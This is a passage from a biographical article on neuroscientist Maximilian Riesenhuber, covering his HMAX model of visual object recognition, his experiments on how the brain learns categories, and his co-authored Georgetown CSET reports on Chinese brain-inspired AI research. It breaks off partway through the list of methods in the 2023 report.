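# Maximilian Riesenhuber: from computational neuroscience to the study of Chinese AI

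## Physics in Frankfurt and the model of object recognition built at MIT, to 2003

Maximilian Riesenhuber is a neuroscientist at Georgetown University Medical Center in Washington, D.C. He studies object recognition, or how the brain identifies things from sensory input even as their position, size, angle and surroundings change. Between 2023 and 2025 he also co-authored three reports on Chinese research towards general AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds most human cognitive skills across many tasks. His co-authors, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, work at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group. Part of the Chinese research draws on findings about how the brain works, so judging whether such a paper matters requires knowledge of neuroscience, which Riesenhuber has. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he and Tomaso Poggio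 built an influential model of how visual cortex recognizes objects, and on his Georgetown page he gives the needs of artificial intelligence as one reason for doing such work.

### Decision tables and self-organizing maps

The earliest paper on Riesenhuber's publication list concerns older, rule-based AI. *Comprehensibility Improvement of Tabular Knowledge Bases* (Sugiura, Riesenhuber and Koseki, 1993) describes a way to make the tables of rules in expert systems easier to read. Expert systems are programs that apply rules supplied by human specialists. Riesenhuber gave his address as the Institute of Theoretical Physics in Frankfurt; his two co-authors worked for the electronics company NEC in Kawasaki. The same rules can be written as several tables that are logically equivalent and equally short, but some are much harder to read. For example, a rule about who may drink alcohol could allow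 "men, and women who are not pregnant" or "anyone who is not pregnant, and pregnant men". Both versions allow the same people, but the second includes a case that does not occur. The paper's algorithm rearranged tables to avoid such confusing conditions. On seven of eleven real knowledge bases it produced the same table as a human editor, and on the other four it produced a different but still readable one.

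Riesenhuber took his master's degree in physics at the University of Frankfurt in 1995, according to his Georgetown University biography. By then, or soon after, he was working with Hans-Ulrich Bauer and Theo Geisel on how maps form in the brain. Neighbouring points on the skin send signals to neighbouring points on the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, so the cortex holds a map of the body surface. As *Multi-scale metrics and self-organizing maps* (2018) explains, similar maps exist for the retina and for the pitch of sounds, and important regions such as the hands and mouth take up a disproportionate share of the body map.

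The self-organizing map, an algorithm by Teuvo Kohonen, produces such an arrangement without a teacher. It starts with a grid of model neurons. Each neuron has a list of weights, *w*, which describes the stimulus that excites it most. When a stimulus *v* arrives, the program finds the neuron whose weights lie closest to *v*. It then moves the weights of that neuron, and to a lesser degree those of its neighbours on the grid, a small step towards the stimulus:

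Δw = ε · h · (v − w)

Here ε is the step size, and h falls with distance on the grid, from 1 at the best-matching neuron towards 0. After many stimuli, neighbouring neurons respond to similar ones.

In the simpler version of the algorithm, the modeller decides beforehand which features a neuron can have, such as a preferred orientation. In the more general, high-dimensional version, the stimulus is a whole pattern of input activity, and each neuron's receptive field forms during learning. A receptive field is the region of the visual field, with its pattern of light and dark, that drives the neuron. The high-dimensional version is closer to biology, but it had proved difficult to analyse mathematically.

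In *Analyzing phase transitions in high-dimensional self-organizing maps*, Riesenhuber, Bauer and Geisel (1996) applied the physics of phase transitions, in which a small change in a parameter such as temperature tips a system from one kind of order into another, as when water freezes. They treated a map whose neurons have round receptive fields and a map whose neurons have elongated, oriented ones as two states of one system, with the model's parameters in place of temperature. For each candidate state, they evaluated a distortion function, a single number for how poorly that state arranges the stimuli over the neurons. They compared these numbers to predict which state should form under which conditions. The method needs only an assumption about how the stimuli divide up among the neurons, not knowledge of the receptive fields themselves. Computer simulations agreed well with the calculated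 boundaries between the states.

Riesenhuber, Bauer and colleagues (1998) later drew a biological conclusion from this in *Breaking Rotational Symmetry in a Self-Organizing Map-Model for Orientation Map Development*. Neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to edges of a particular orientation. The paper proved that in its model even stimuli without any preferred direction can produce oriented receptive fields and an orderly map of orientations, so the preference need not come from edges in the input. The proof does not establish what happens in a developing brain, but the model did reproduce the observed tendency of lines of equal orientation to cross the borders between left-eye and right-eye territory at right angles.

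### Specific and tolerant at once

Riesenhuber had moved to MIT before that paper came out. *Analysis of SOM-Based Models for the Development of Visual Maps* (Bauer, Riesenhuber and colleagues, 1997) already lists him at MIT's Center for Biological and Computational Learning. He received his doctorate in computational neuroscience from MIT in 2000, under Poggio. His work there turned to what the cortex does with oriented edges once it has detected them.

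Visual signals reach the cortex at the primary visual area, V1. The ventral visual stream, a chain of areas that identifies what an animal sees, runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Some IT neurons respond strongly to one complex object, such as a particular face, and hardly at all to others. They keep doing so when the object moves a little or changes size. It is hard for a neuron to do both, because two different faces in the same place excite the eye's light receptors in much the same way, while one face shown in two places excites entirely different receptors.

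David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel encountered a small version of this puzzle around 1960, when they recorded from the visual cortex of cats. They found simple cells, whose receptive fields are divided into regions that respond to light and regions that respond to dark, so an edge or bar must be in a specific position to make them fire. They also found complex cells, which also prefer a certain orientation but respond to a bar anywhere in a larger field. In Ringach's (2004) summary, Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell receives signals from simple cells that share an orientation but differ in position, and fires when any of them does.

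### How HMAX works

Riesenhuber and Poggio extended this scheme to IT in a 1999 paper in *Nature Neuroscience*. Their model is called HMAX, which *A neuromorphic approach to image processing and machine vision* (2022) spells out as "Hierarchical Model and X". It alternates two kinds of layer. Units in S (simple) layers match a template, which makes the features more complex, and units in C (complex) layers pool the outputs of many S units, which makes the response more tolerant.

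The input is an image of 160 by 160 pixels, standing for five degrees of the visual field. In the S1 layer, each unit compares a small patch of the image, I, with an edge-like filter, w, and its response is the size of their product:

s = |w · I|

The filters come in four orientations, 45 degrees apart, and in a range of sizes, and they cover the image densely.

Each C1 unit receives the outputs of S1 units that share one orientation but differ in position and size. It passes on only the largest:

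c = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

This is the MAX operation, and the paper's main claim concerns it. Suppose that four S1 units respond to vertical bars at four neighbouring places. Outputs of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 mean that there is a clear vertical bar in one place, while four outputs of 0.3 mean a faint resemblance everywhere and a real bar nowhere. The maxima are 0.9 and 0.3, but both sets add up to 1.2, so the obvious alternative, a unit that sums its inputs, gives the same result for both. If clutter near the bar in the first case raises the three weak inputs from 0.1 to 0.5, the maximum stays at 0.9, but the sum doubles to 2.4 although the bar has not changed. Summing also fails when an object grows, because a larger object excites more of the inputs and raises the total.

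S2 units combine C1 units with different orientations at the same place, so that they respond to something like a corner or a crossing. In the basic version each takes two inputs, and its response peaks when both equal 1:

s = exp{−[(c₁ − 1)² + (c₂ − 1)²] / 2}

An S2 unit's response is 1 when both its inputs are 1, about 0.61 when one of them is 0, and about 0.37 when both are 0. Four orientations give six pairs, so there are six types of S2 feature. C2 units then apply the MAX operation again, across the whole image. Four more C2 units take their input directly from C1, for a total of ten. At this stage the model retains how strongly each feature is present somewhere in the image but discards its location.

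At the top sit the view-tuned units, the model's counterpart to the selective neurons of IT. To make one, Riesenhuber and Poggio showed the model a single view of an object and stored the C2 responses as a list, w. For any later image with C2 responses c, the unit's output is a bell-shaped function of the distance between the two lists:

v = exp(−‖c − w‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly the response falls off. Nothing below this level changed with experience in the version they simulated. Tolerance to position and size comes free with the architecture, so one view is enough. Rotation in depth is another matter, since the features of an object change unpredictably as it turns, and for that the model needs several stored views. Riesenhuber and Poggio, in *Neural mechanisms of object recognition*, a review of 2002, give the example of a new face: its frontal view does not contain enough information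 to predict the profile.

Riesenhuber and Poggio suggested that neurons could compute a maximum through circuits in which neighbouring cells inhibit one another, so that the most active one prevails. Such a circuit would only approximate the operation, and they described the approximation as a weighted average in which the weight of each input s is exp(p · s) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all inputs. For the inputs 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the result is the plain average of 0.3 at p = 0 and 0.899 at p = 10, and it approaches the maximum of 0.9 as p grows. In a simplified model with two layers, recognition held up under such approximations.

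### The comparison with monkey neurons

The data came from an earlier experiment by Nikos Logothetis, Jon Pauls and Poggio, who had trained monkeys to recognize objects that looked like bent paperclips and then recorded from neurons in IT. The monkeys had no prior experience of such objects, so the experimenters could estimate how much change in the object a neuron tolerates after it has, in effect, learned one view. They could also compare the neuron's response to that object with its responses to many similar clips, the distractors. Invariance can then be defined exactly as the range of changes in position, size or rotation over which a neuron responds more strongly to its own object than to any of the distractors.

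Riesenhuber and Poggio gave the model the same task, using 21 view-tuned units, each built for a different paperclip, and 60 distractor clips. They also tested a richer version with 256 types of S2 feature, in which each S2 unit takes four C1 inputs instead of two. The averages were as follows.

| | Rotation in depth | Change of size | Change of position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey IT neurons | 42° | about 2 octaves (±1) | about 4° (±2°) |
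| Model, 10 features | 30.9° | 2.1 octaves | 4.6° |
| Model, the best 40 of 256 features per unit | 36.2° | 1.9 octaves | 4.4° |
| Model, all 256 features | 47° | 2.4 octaves | 4.7° |

(An octave is a doubling in size.) The figures for size and position match closely, and those for rotation less so. The monkeys' 42° probably overstates the rotation that one view supports, because the clips rocked back and forth by 15° during training. Riesenhuber and Poggio also knew the recordings when they built the model, so the match shows that such a mechanism could produce the data but does not rule out others.

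Clutter was a harder test. When a second paperclip appeared beside the preferred one, the version with ten features gave the right answer in only 40 per cent of cases. The rate rose to 90 per cent with 256 features, of which each unit used only the 40 that its preferred paperclip activated most. Ignoring the other features reduced interference from the second paperclip.

Perhaps the best evidence in the paper is a result that Riesenhuber and Poggio had not fitted to any data. They cut images into 4, 16, 64 or 256 tiles and shuffled them, and the model's responses dropped steeply as the tiles got smaller. Although C2 units discard the positions of features, the model can still tell an object from a jumbled version of itself, because it uses so many overlapping features that almost any cut destroys some of them. They learned only afterwards of a study by Rufin Vogels, who had recorded much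 the same decline in monkey IT neurons with scrambled pictures of trees.

### Recordings from cats and a version for computer vision

Riesenhuber also worked with two physiologists to test whether real cells take a maximum, as the model assumes. Lampl, Ferster, Poggio and Riesenhuber (2004) measured the voltage inside complex cells in the primary visual cortex of anesthetized cats while bars appeared in the cell's receptive field, either alone or in pairs. If a cell summed its inputs, its response to a pair would equal the two single responses added together. Most cells did not respond this way. In many, the response was close to the larger of the two, as the model requires, regardless of the distance between the bars or their relative strength. But the behaviour varied between cells, and even within one cell between arrangements of bars. The MAX rule was the best description on average,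 and Lampl and colleagues attributed MAX-like behaviour to only a subset of complex cells. The experiment also bears directly on only one stage of the model, C1, although the model assumes the same operation much further along the ventral stream, beyond the area recorded.

In *Non-linearity of spatial integration varies across layers of primary visual cortex*, Cagnol, Antolík and colleagues (2025) found that complex cells in the upper layers respond to combined inputs with far less than the sum of their responses to each input alone. Complex cells in the deep layers add their inputs almost linearly, as do simple cells. The simple-cell result fits HMAX well, but the difference among complex cells suggests that a MAX-like rule, where it holds, applies to only some of them. A response below the sum is also weaker evidence for such a rule than a response equal to the maximum, since several other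 rules would produce it too.

Engineers judged the model by whether it worked on photographs. *Robust Object Recognition with Cortex-like Mechanisms*, published in 2007 by Thomas Serre, Lior Wolf, Stanley Bileschi, Riesenhuber and Poggio, presented a version for computer vision. The main change was in the S2 layer, where the program used patches stored from training images as templates instead of combinations fixed by hand. It then passed the C2 responses to a standard classifier. For a few years, models of this family could compete with other computer-vision methods on common collections of test images.

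### HMAX and deep learning

HMAX resembles the convolutional neural networks used in modern image recognition, which also alternate layers that match small filters across an image with layers that pool the results, often by taking the maximum. *A hierarchical framework for object recognition* (2014) maps the simple-cell stage of HMAX to convolution and the complex-cell stage to pooling.

HMAX and convolutional networks resemble each other because both draw on the neocognitron, a network of alternating S and C layers that the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima published in 1980 and modelled on Hubel and Wiesel's cells. Riesenhuber and Poggio took their notation from it. Convolutional networks trained on labelled examples appeared at the end of the 1980s, a decade before HMAX. Riesenhuber and Poggio also borrowed from engineering. They said the MAX operation began as a guess at how the cortex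 might do what machine-vision programs did when they slid a window across an image and kept the best match. Unlike its predecessors, the 1999 paper compared its model numerically with recorded neurons. It did not cause the deep learning that took over computer vision after 2012, which relied on much larger networks, much more data and training all layers together.

Those networks soon outdid HMAX as models of object recognition. Charles Cadieu had worked with Riesenhuber and Poggio on a model of V4 neurons, published in 2007. In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded from 168 sites in the IT cortex of two macaques while the animals viewed 1,960 images for a tenth of a second each. The images showed 49 objects from seven categories, such as cars, fruits and animals, in widely varying positions, sizes and poses on unrelated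 backgrounds. The researchers then measured how easily one could read an object's category from the neurons' responses and from the outputs of several models.

HMAX did only slightly better than crude models of V1 and V2, which stayed near chance. When the researchers gave every model the same number of outputs and the same noise as the neural recordings, HMAX was near chance too. The best deep network matched IT. The deep networks also predicted the responses of individual IT sites better than earlier models had, and about as well as recordings from V4 did. Their grouping of the objects was closer to IT's, while HMAX's was very different from it. No model accounted for all the variation in the neurons' responses that a model could in principle explain.

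This result counts heavily against HMAX as an account of how the ventral stream works, but Cadieu and colleagues used a later variant of the model, not the 1999 version, and they note that such models do well when objects vary less. More important, the winning networks differed from HMAX in several ways at once. They had seven to nine layers, where the older models had three or four, and their makers had trained every layer on millions of labelled images. They still alternated matching and pooling, as HMAX does. The comparison is therefore evidence against shallow networks with hand-set or lightly trained features, and much less against the general design that HMAX shares with its rivals.

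As a practical system, HMAX is now used mostly for comparison with other models. *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition* (2015) groups it with "shallow models", and *Improving VisNet for Object Recognition* (2025) still uses it as a baseline for other brain-inspired designs. Its scientific ideas have lasted better. One is that a single pass of signals up the ventral stream, without feedback, can account for much of rapid recognition. Another is the division between general shape features, useful for any object, and units at the top that learn a particular task.

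Riesenhuber worked on that division in his last years at MIT, where he stayed after his doctorate. In a 2002 review, he and Poggio extended the hierarchy beyond IT to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. By then, they and the neuroscientists David Freedman and Earl Miller had begun to look for the same boundary in monkeys that sorted pictures of cats and dogs. In 2003 Riesenhuber left for Georgetown to set up his own laboratory.

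## How the brain learns categories: the Georgetown laboratory since 2003

At Georgetown, Riesenhuber added experiments on people to the modelling he had done at MIT. His laboratory compares a model's predictions with volunteers' performance on a task and with two kinds of brain recording. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. It locates these changes to within a few millimetres, but they lag the activity by seconds. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity from the scalp, timing it to the millisecond but locating it only roughly.

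In 2005 the National Science Foundation gave him a CAREER award, a five-year, $742,000 grant for promising young faculty. He told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that a computational model of recognition might also help cash machines recognize faces and speed up the analysis of satellite images. He applied the same techniques to neural disorders with a separate grant from the National Institutes of Health. His Georgetown biography also lists industry, the Department of Defense and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, among his funders. *Technology Review* put him on its TR100, a list of 100 innovators aged 35 or younger. He is now a professor and co-director of the university's Center for Neuroengineering. In 2024 Georgetown gave 20-year service medals to him and Xiong Jiang, his co-author on many of the laboratory's studies.

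### Cats, dogs and the two-stage account

Much of this work tests a two-stage account of category learning. In the first stage, visual cortex learns to tell shapes apart regardless of the task. In the second, later areas, chiefly in the frontal lobe, learn which shapes share a label for the current task. The second stage is needed because resemblance alone would sort some objects wrongly: an apple and a banana are both food although they look different, while a billiard ball looks like an apple but is not food. Separating the stages would be efficient, because someone who has learned to sort cars by maker could learn to sort them by price by retraining only the second stage.

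The first evidence came from the monkey experiments that Riesenhuber had begun at MIT. In *Categorical Representation of Visual Stimuli in the Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, Freedman, Riesenhuber and colleagues (2001) used a computer to blend pictures of three cats and three dogs in varying proportions. An image counted as a cat if more than half of it came from cats. An image that was 60 per cent cat differed by 20 points from both an 80 per cent cat image and a 40 per cent cat image, but it shared a category only with the 80 per cent one.

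A monkey saw one image for 600 milliseconds, waited a second and then saw another. It had to release a lever if both belonged to the same category. Because releasing the lever signalled a match and not "cat" or "dog", a neuron that responded differently to cats and dogs could not simply be preparing a movement. The two monkeys were right about 90 per cent of the time, even with 60:40 blends of cat and dog.

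The researchers recorded from 395 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex. Of the 253 that responded to the first image or during the wait, 82 fired at different rates for cats and for dogs. To separate category from resemblance, the team measured how much a neuron's firing rate changed between images on opposite sides of the boundary (B) and between equally similar images on the same side (W). The fuller account by Freedman, Riesenhuber and colleagues (2002), in *Visual Categorization and the Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, combines the two in an index:

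index = (B − W) / (B + W)

A neuron that responds only to appearance scores about 0, and one that responds only to category scores 1. If the firing rate changes by 3 spikes a second within a category (W) and by 4.5 across the boundary (B), the index is 0.2. In the 2001 data, among neurons that distinguished the images at all, B was on average 1.30 times W while the image was visible and 1.49 times W during the wait. So category mattered more than appearance, but many single neurons were still quite sensitive to appearance.

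The monkeys had never seen cats or dogs before training, which suggests that they had learned the distinction. To check, the team retrained one monkey on three new categories, each built around one cat and one dog, and it answered more than 85 per cent correctly. The activity of 103 neurons from the same region no longer reflected the old division between cats and dogs, but it did reflect the new categories during the wait. This is the most persuasive result in the study, although it rests on one animal.

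If the frontal lobe supplies the label, the inferior temporal cortex (IT) should deal mainly with shape. The group first compared the two areas in 2003. In *Task Dependence of Visual and Category Representations*, McKee, Riesenhuber and colleagues (2014) reanalyzed part of those recordings and added a third monkey. The monkeys had alternated between sorting blends of cats and dogs and just looking at them for juice. One test used a classifier, a program that learned to identify the category from neural activity. The researchers trained it on responses to blends of some of the cats and dogs and tested it on responses to blends of the others, so it could not succeed by recognizing a particular animal.

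During sorting, category signals were stronger in prefrontal cortex than in inferior temporal cortex (IT), and the prefrontal signals weakened when the monkeys only looked at the images. In IT, the task had only a small, late effect on category signals. But neurons in both areas distinguished individual images better when the monkeys had to sort them. IT also changes with experience. The same monkeys had always trained with the images upright, and *Experience-Dependent Sharpening of Visual Shape Selectivity in Inferior Temporal Cortex* (Freedman, Riesenhuber and colleagues, 2005) reports that their IT neurons were more selective for these familiar images than for rotated copies.

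Recordings like these show where the brain carries information, but they cannot establish which area an animal needs for categorization. Lesions provide better evidence of that. IT has two parts, TEO and TE, with TE one step further along the visual pathway. *Enhanced neural plasticity in monkey TE compared to TEO during learning* describes earlier work in which losing either part impaired categorization mildly, while losing both caused a severe and lasting impairment. Categorization therefore clearly depends on temporal cortex, but the lesions don't show whether that cortex only supplies shapes to the frontal lobe or also learns labels.

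### Measuring selectivity in people

Researchers can rarely record from single neurons in people, and fMRI measures only the combined effect of the many neurons in each small volume of the brain. The Georgetown laboratory therefore relied on fMRI rapid adaptation, which uses the fact that neurons respond less to a stimulus they have just responded to.

The researcher first shows the same image twice in quick succession. The neurons that responded to the first showing respond less to the second, so the signal for the pair is low. The researcher then shows two different images. If the same neurons respond to both, the signal stays low, but if the second image activates other neurons, the signal rises. This rise is called "release from adaptation". By increasing the difference between the images in small steps, the researcher can estimate how finely the neurons distinguish them.

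In a hypothetical patch of 100 neurons, every neuron responds to both of two similar cars. After training, 50 respond only to the first car and 50 only to the second, each twice as strongly as before. The patch's total response to either car is unchanged, so an ordinary scan detects no difference. But showing the two cars one after the other now produces a higher signal than before training, because the second car activates 50 neurons that have not yet adapted.

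The inference is indirect, however. *Perceptual shape sensitivity to upright and inverted faces* distinguishes neurons that are each as selective as the observer from a population of coarser neurons that can discriminate shapes only jointly. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to compare the scans with how well the person discriminates the images. A lower signal may also come from adaptation in an earlier area that feeds the one under study, or from reduced attention to repeated images.

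In the main human test of the two-stage account, Jiang, Riesenhuber and colleagues trained volunteers to sort images of blended cars into two categories (*Categorization training results in shape- and category-selective human neural plasticity*, 2007). After training, small changes in shape released the lateral occipital cortex, a visual area that responds to objects, from adaptation, whether or not the changes crossed the category boundary. An area in the lateral prefrontal cortex that was active during sorting responded to changes of category. The volunteers also became better at telling the trained cars apart, as the account predicts if training sharpens a representation of shape that other tasks can use.

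Some of the human evidence fits less well. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2008), people learned to categorize some kinds of birds and merely saw others. Afterwards the right fusiform gyrus, a visual area on the underside of the temporal lobe, responded more strongly to the birds they had categorized than to those they had only seen. But the stronger response is not necessarily a category label, since training may simply have drawn attention to the features that distinguish the birds.

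The laboratory found a similar division of labour in hearing. In a 2018 study, Jiang, Riesenhuber and colleagues trained people to categorize monkey calls. According to Georgetown University's summary, one brain area learned to represent the sounds and another sorted them into categories.

### Whole words or parts of words

Laurie Glezer, Jiang and Riesenhuber applied the same method to reading in 2009. The visual word form area, a patch on the underside of the left hemisphere, responds strongly to written words. On a widely held view, its neurons code parts of words, such as letters and pairs of letters, which would explain how people can read a word they have never seen. Glezer and her co-authors argued that the area also contains neurons selective for whole words.

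"Boat" and "coat" share three of their four letters and two of their three adjacent pairs. If the area coded only such parts, many of the same neurons should respond to both words, and the signal for the pair should stay fairly low. Glezer's team found that changing one letter of a real word raised the signal about as much as changing the whole word. With pronounceable nonsense words, the signal rose gradually as more letters changed, as expected if the area codes them by their parts.

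That code could still explain the results if real words contain more familiar combinations of letters. To test this, Glezer, Riesenhuber and colleagues taught volunteers a set of nonsense words in 2015 and scanned them before and after. After training, the brain responded to the learned words as it does to real words, while untrained ones still produced the gradual pattern. Both sets were made of ordinary letter combinations, so familiarity with the parts is a poor explanation for the difference. Feedback from language areas that represent the whole word could also explain it, because fMRI is too slow to separate that feedback from the first sweep of visual signals.

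Based on this work, Riesenhuber suggested in remarks published by Georgetown University that people who cannot learn to read by sounding words out might do better to learn each word as a visual object. For engineers, the word studies and the recordings from monkeys at most support the existing practice of training general visual features once and reusing them for many tasks, but they do not show how to build a better network.

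### Learning a concept from two pictures

*Leveraging Prior Concept Learning Improves Generalization From Few Examples* (2021), which Riesenhuber wrote with Joshua Rule of MIT, bears directly on AI because its experiment was on a neural network. Young children can sometimes learn a word from a single example, while image-recognition networks have typically needed far more. Rule and Riesenhuber proposed that a learner can describe a new thing by its resemblance to concepts it already has. A platypus, for instance, partly resembles a duck, a beaver and a sea otter.

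They trained GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network from 2014, on 2.4 million photographs in 2,000 categories. Its first answer was right for 44.9 per cent of test images, and the right answer was among its top five for 73.0 per cent. They then gave it photographs from 100 categories that it had not learned and recorded its activity at four depths. The deepest level, just before the network's final decision, had 2,000 "conceptual" features, one for each category it had learned. The level just below had 4,096 visual features that were more general, and the other two sets of features came from earlier in the network.

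For each set, Rule and Riesenhuber trained simple yes-or-no classifiers to recognize each new category. A classifier received between 1 and 64 positive examples and an equal number of negative ones, which came at random from the other 99 categories. With 20 random selections for every category and every number of examples, this made 14,000 classifiers per set. The measure of success was

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

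where H is the share of positive images the classifier accepts, F is the share of negative images it wrongly accepts, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives 0, and accepting 84 per cent of the positives and 16 per cent of the negatives gives about 2.

The conceptual features did better than the general ones with 2 to 32 positive examples, and the gap was widest with the fewest examples. With 64, the gap shrank to 0.041 and was no longer statistically significant. With a single positive example, performance was generally poor. Rule and Riesenhuber point out that experiments on how people learn from one example contrast the new item with a related, familiar one, while the negative examples in their own study were random.

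The network computes its conceptual features entirely from the layers below, so they add no information about the image, but they describe it more usefully. Among thousands of general features, many combinations will fit two pictures by accident and fail on the third. A description such as "rather like a bicycle wheel, not at all like a fence" is more likely to hold for the next car wheel. The benefit depends on relevant earlier learning. The network had already learned to recognise bicycle wheels, steering wheels and wheelchairs before it was trained on car wheels, and the benefit would presumably be smaller for an object unlike anything in its training. Rule and Riesenhuber also suggest that the anterior (front) part of the temporal lobe does for people what the conceptual layer does here, which the simulation makes plausible but does not test.

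AI has since made learning from a few examples routine, using a different method. In the same month, January 2021, OpenAI presented CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with their captions. It could sort photographs into categories using only the categories' written names, and on a standard test it matched an older network that had trained on more than a million labelled examples. Current general-purpose models can often learn a new visual category from one or two pictures in a prompt. This supports the principle that broad earlier learning reduces the number of examples needed later, though the models' earlier learning takes far more captioned pictures than a child sees. *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?* (2023) tested 70 people on 64 tasks with unfamiliar objects and found that they learned quickly but also made mistakes.

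### Out of the frontal bottleneck

The laboratory's most recent work is on how the brain stores a category so well that using it takes almost no effort. The prefrontal cortex can typically handle only one demanding task at a time, which is why a learner driver cannot also hold a conversation. In June 2026, Patrick Cox, Riesenhuber and four colleagues published a study on what changes with long practice.

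Volunteers sorted images of blended cars into two arbitrary categories, mostly at home on a phone or laptop. They completed more than 30,000 trials over five to ten weeks, according to Georgetown University's *Georgetown Researchers Show How Brain Rewires Itself To Enable True Multitasking* (2026). Lehigh University's *The Brain's Shortcut to Mastering New Skills* reports that the team recorded brain activity with fMRI and EEG after about 6,000 trials, or four hours, and again at the end of training.

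At the first point, sorting activated the prefrontal cortex. By the second point, an area in the temporal cortex distinguished the categories itself, and EEG showed a category signal in under 200 milliseconds. The area's activity had become less closely linked to that of the prefrontal cortex and more closely to that of regions that control movement. The volunteers had become better at sorting cars while watching for coloured discs at the edge of the screen. Those in whom the link between the temporal area and the frontal lobe had weakened most improved most.

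This changes the two-stage account. In the 2007 experiment, visual cortex learned the shapes, while the frontal lobe represented their labels. The new result suggests that this division describes the first hours of learning, and that with enough practice temporal cortex also comes to represent the labels. While it still directs the task, the frontal lobe may train a direct route from sensory to motor areas until that route works alone. Cox and colleagues have not yet studied what causes the change.

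The design has a clear advantage over earlier studies, which scanned people only after they had become experts and so could not show what practice had changed. But ScienceAlert's *Your brain really can learn to multitask and scientists just revealed how* reports 11 participants, and a correlation across 11 people can easily depend on one or two of them. Weaker links also do not prove that the prefrontal cortex has become unnecessary. Researchers would have to disrupt it and see whether people could still do the sorting. *Cognitive Capacity Limits Are Remediated by Practice-Induced Plasticity* (2020) traced gains in multitasking to a different connection, between the putamen, deep in the brain, and an area that helps prepare movements. Its participants had far less practice, so the two findings may reflect different stages of learning.

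Riesenhuber told his university that a skill stored in temporal cortex can serve as a building block for the next one, and that current AI models lack this capability. The experiment did not test any AI system, but it suggests that engineers could try letting a slow, flexible system learn a task first and then transferring the result to a fast, permanent one. The Army Research Laboratory and the National Science Foundation helped fund the study.

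Two conference posters address the same question. *From System 2 to System 1*, from November 2025, is about how the brain learns "deep" concepts. Its title uses psychologists' names for slow, deliberate thought (System 2) and fast, automatic thought (System 1). *How the Brain Can Build on Prior Learning: A Model and a Supporting Experiment* followed in August 2026. The brain scans only suggest that moving a learned category out of the frontal system makes the next one easier to learn, and the laboratory could test this in a computer model.

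## Joining the CSET studies of Chinese AI, 2020 to 2024

In July 2023 Riesenhuber co-authored a report on Chinese AI published by CSET, which is part of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service. Since January 2019, CSET has studied how new technologies affect security.

William Hannas, CSET's lead analyst, was formerly the CIA's senior expert for China open-source analysis, which uses only publicly available material. According to CSET's profile *William Hannas*, he started out on submarines and as a codebreaker, and later took a doctorate in East Asian languages and linguistics. Huey-Meei Chang studied mathematical statistics in Taiwan and worked there as a data analyst in biomedical research. She then taught the analysis of Chinese documents at US government agencies for 12 years before joining CSET in 2019, according to CSET's profile *Huey-Meei Chang*. Their subject soon required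 a neuroscientist, which neither of them is.

### Why the programme needed neuroscientists

The Chinese government's AI plan of 2017 treats brain-inspired AI, which is designed using findings about how the brain works, as a path to general AI. In a 2021 article, Hannas and Chang pointed out that a state plan of 2006 had already made brain science and cognition a top research priority, nine years before AI first appeared in a ministry notice. Hannas told Kuo (2024), in *China's National Power and Artificial Intelligence*, that Western AI researchers play down the links between AI and the brain while Chinese researchers embrace them. As evidence, he cited a survey in which 84 per cent of Chinese AI scientists rated brain-inspired AI as more likely to succeed.

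For that survey, reported in *China AI-Brain Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2020) wrote to nearly 850 researchers and received only 49 complete answers, 24 of them from specialists in brain-inspired AI. The 84 per cent is therefore about 41 people, and about half of all respondents had a professional stake in the matter. The question was about which approach would have the most impact over the next five years, which is not quite the same as which would succeed.

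The 2020 report drew more useful evidence from neuroscientists, who could judge what a list of budgets and institutes would not reveal. Christof Koch of the Allen Institute for Brain Science read the manuscript, which covered a Chinese Academy of Sciences programme to map the brain's functional connections, with a budget of 600 million yuan ($84 million) over ten years. He said the programme had so far produced only modest new insights, judging by the absence of papers in leading journals. Jennifer Wang, a co-author and computational neuroscientist working as a contractor at DARPA, appraised the Chinese research. She thought that many provincial institutes had taken the extra funding in 2016 and continued their existing research, although a core of scientists was pursuing brain-inspired AI in earnest. Hannas and colleagues concluded that the national effort was genuine but found no sign of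 an imminent breakthrough to general AI.

Two years later, in *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) described work at about 30 Chinese institutions on three paths to general AI: mainstream machine learning, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which pass signals directly between a brain and a computer. They chose the institutions by their standing, research and stated aims. In a footnote, they announced a further study, "China's Cognitive AI Research", which became the July 2023 report.

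Riesenhuber is neither an author of the 2020 and 2022 reports nor thanked in them. The list of people on CSET's *China Aims To Replicate Human Brain in Bid To Dominate Global AI* (2023) has the date July 2023 beside his name, the month the first joint report came out. He and CSET do not appear to have explained publicly how the collaboration began. The most likely explanation is that they shared a university and an interest, but this is an inference. CSET needed someone who could judge neuroscience papers, and on his Georgetown University page Riesenhuber lists "augmented cognition", the extension of human abilities through combined brain-machine systems, as one aim of his work.

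### The 2023 report on cognitive AI

CSET published *China's Cognitive AI Research* by Hannas, Chang, Riesenhuber and the data scientist Daniel Chou. Chinese scientists had said publicly that they were working towards general AI. The four authors wanted to know whether the scientists' papers, mainly from 2018 to 2022, supported this claim.

They distinguished brain-inspired AI from cognitive AI, which aims to reproduce human cognitive skills whether or not it copies the brain. Their example of cognitive AI was large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. They collected papers of both kinds, so a paper on machine reasoning could qualify without mentioning neurons. They excluded pure neuroscience and studies that only used AI to analyse brain data.

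The method had eight steps:

1. Draw up Chinese and English search terms that cover the field.
2. Run them on the internet and in collections of academic journals.
3. Have experts cut down the results by content.
4. Use details of the selected papers, such as authors and funding codes, to search again.
5. Merge the collections and work out which names refer to the same person or institution.
6. Have experts assess what the papers contain and how good they are.
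7. Identify the leading people and institutions.
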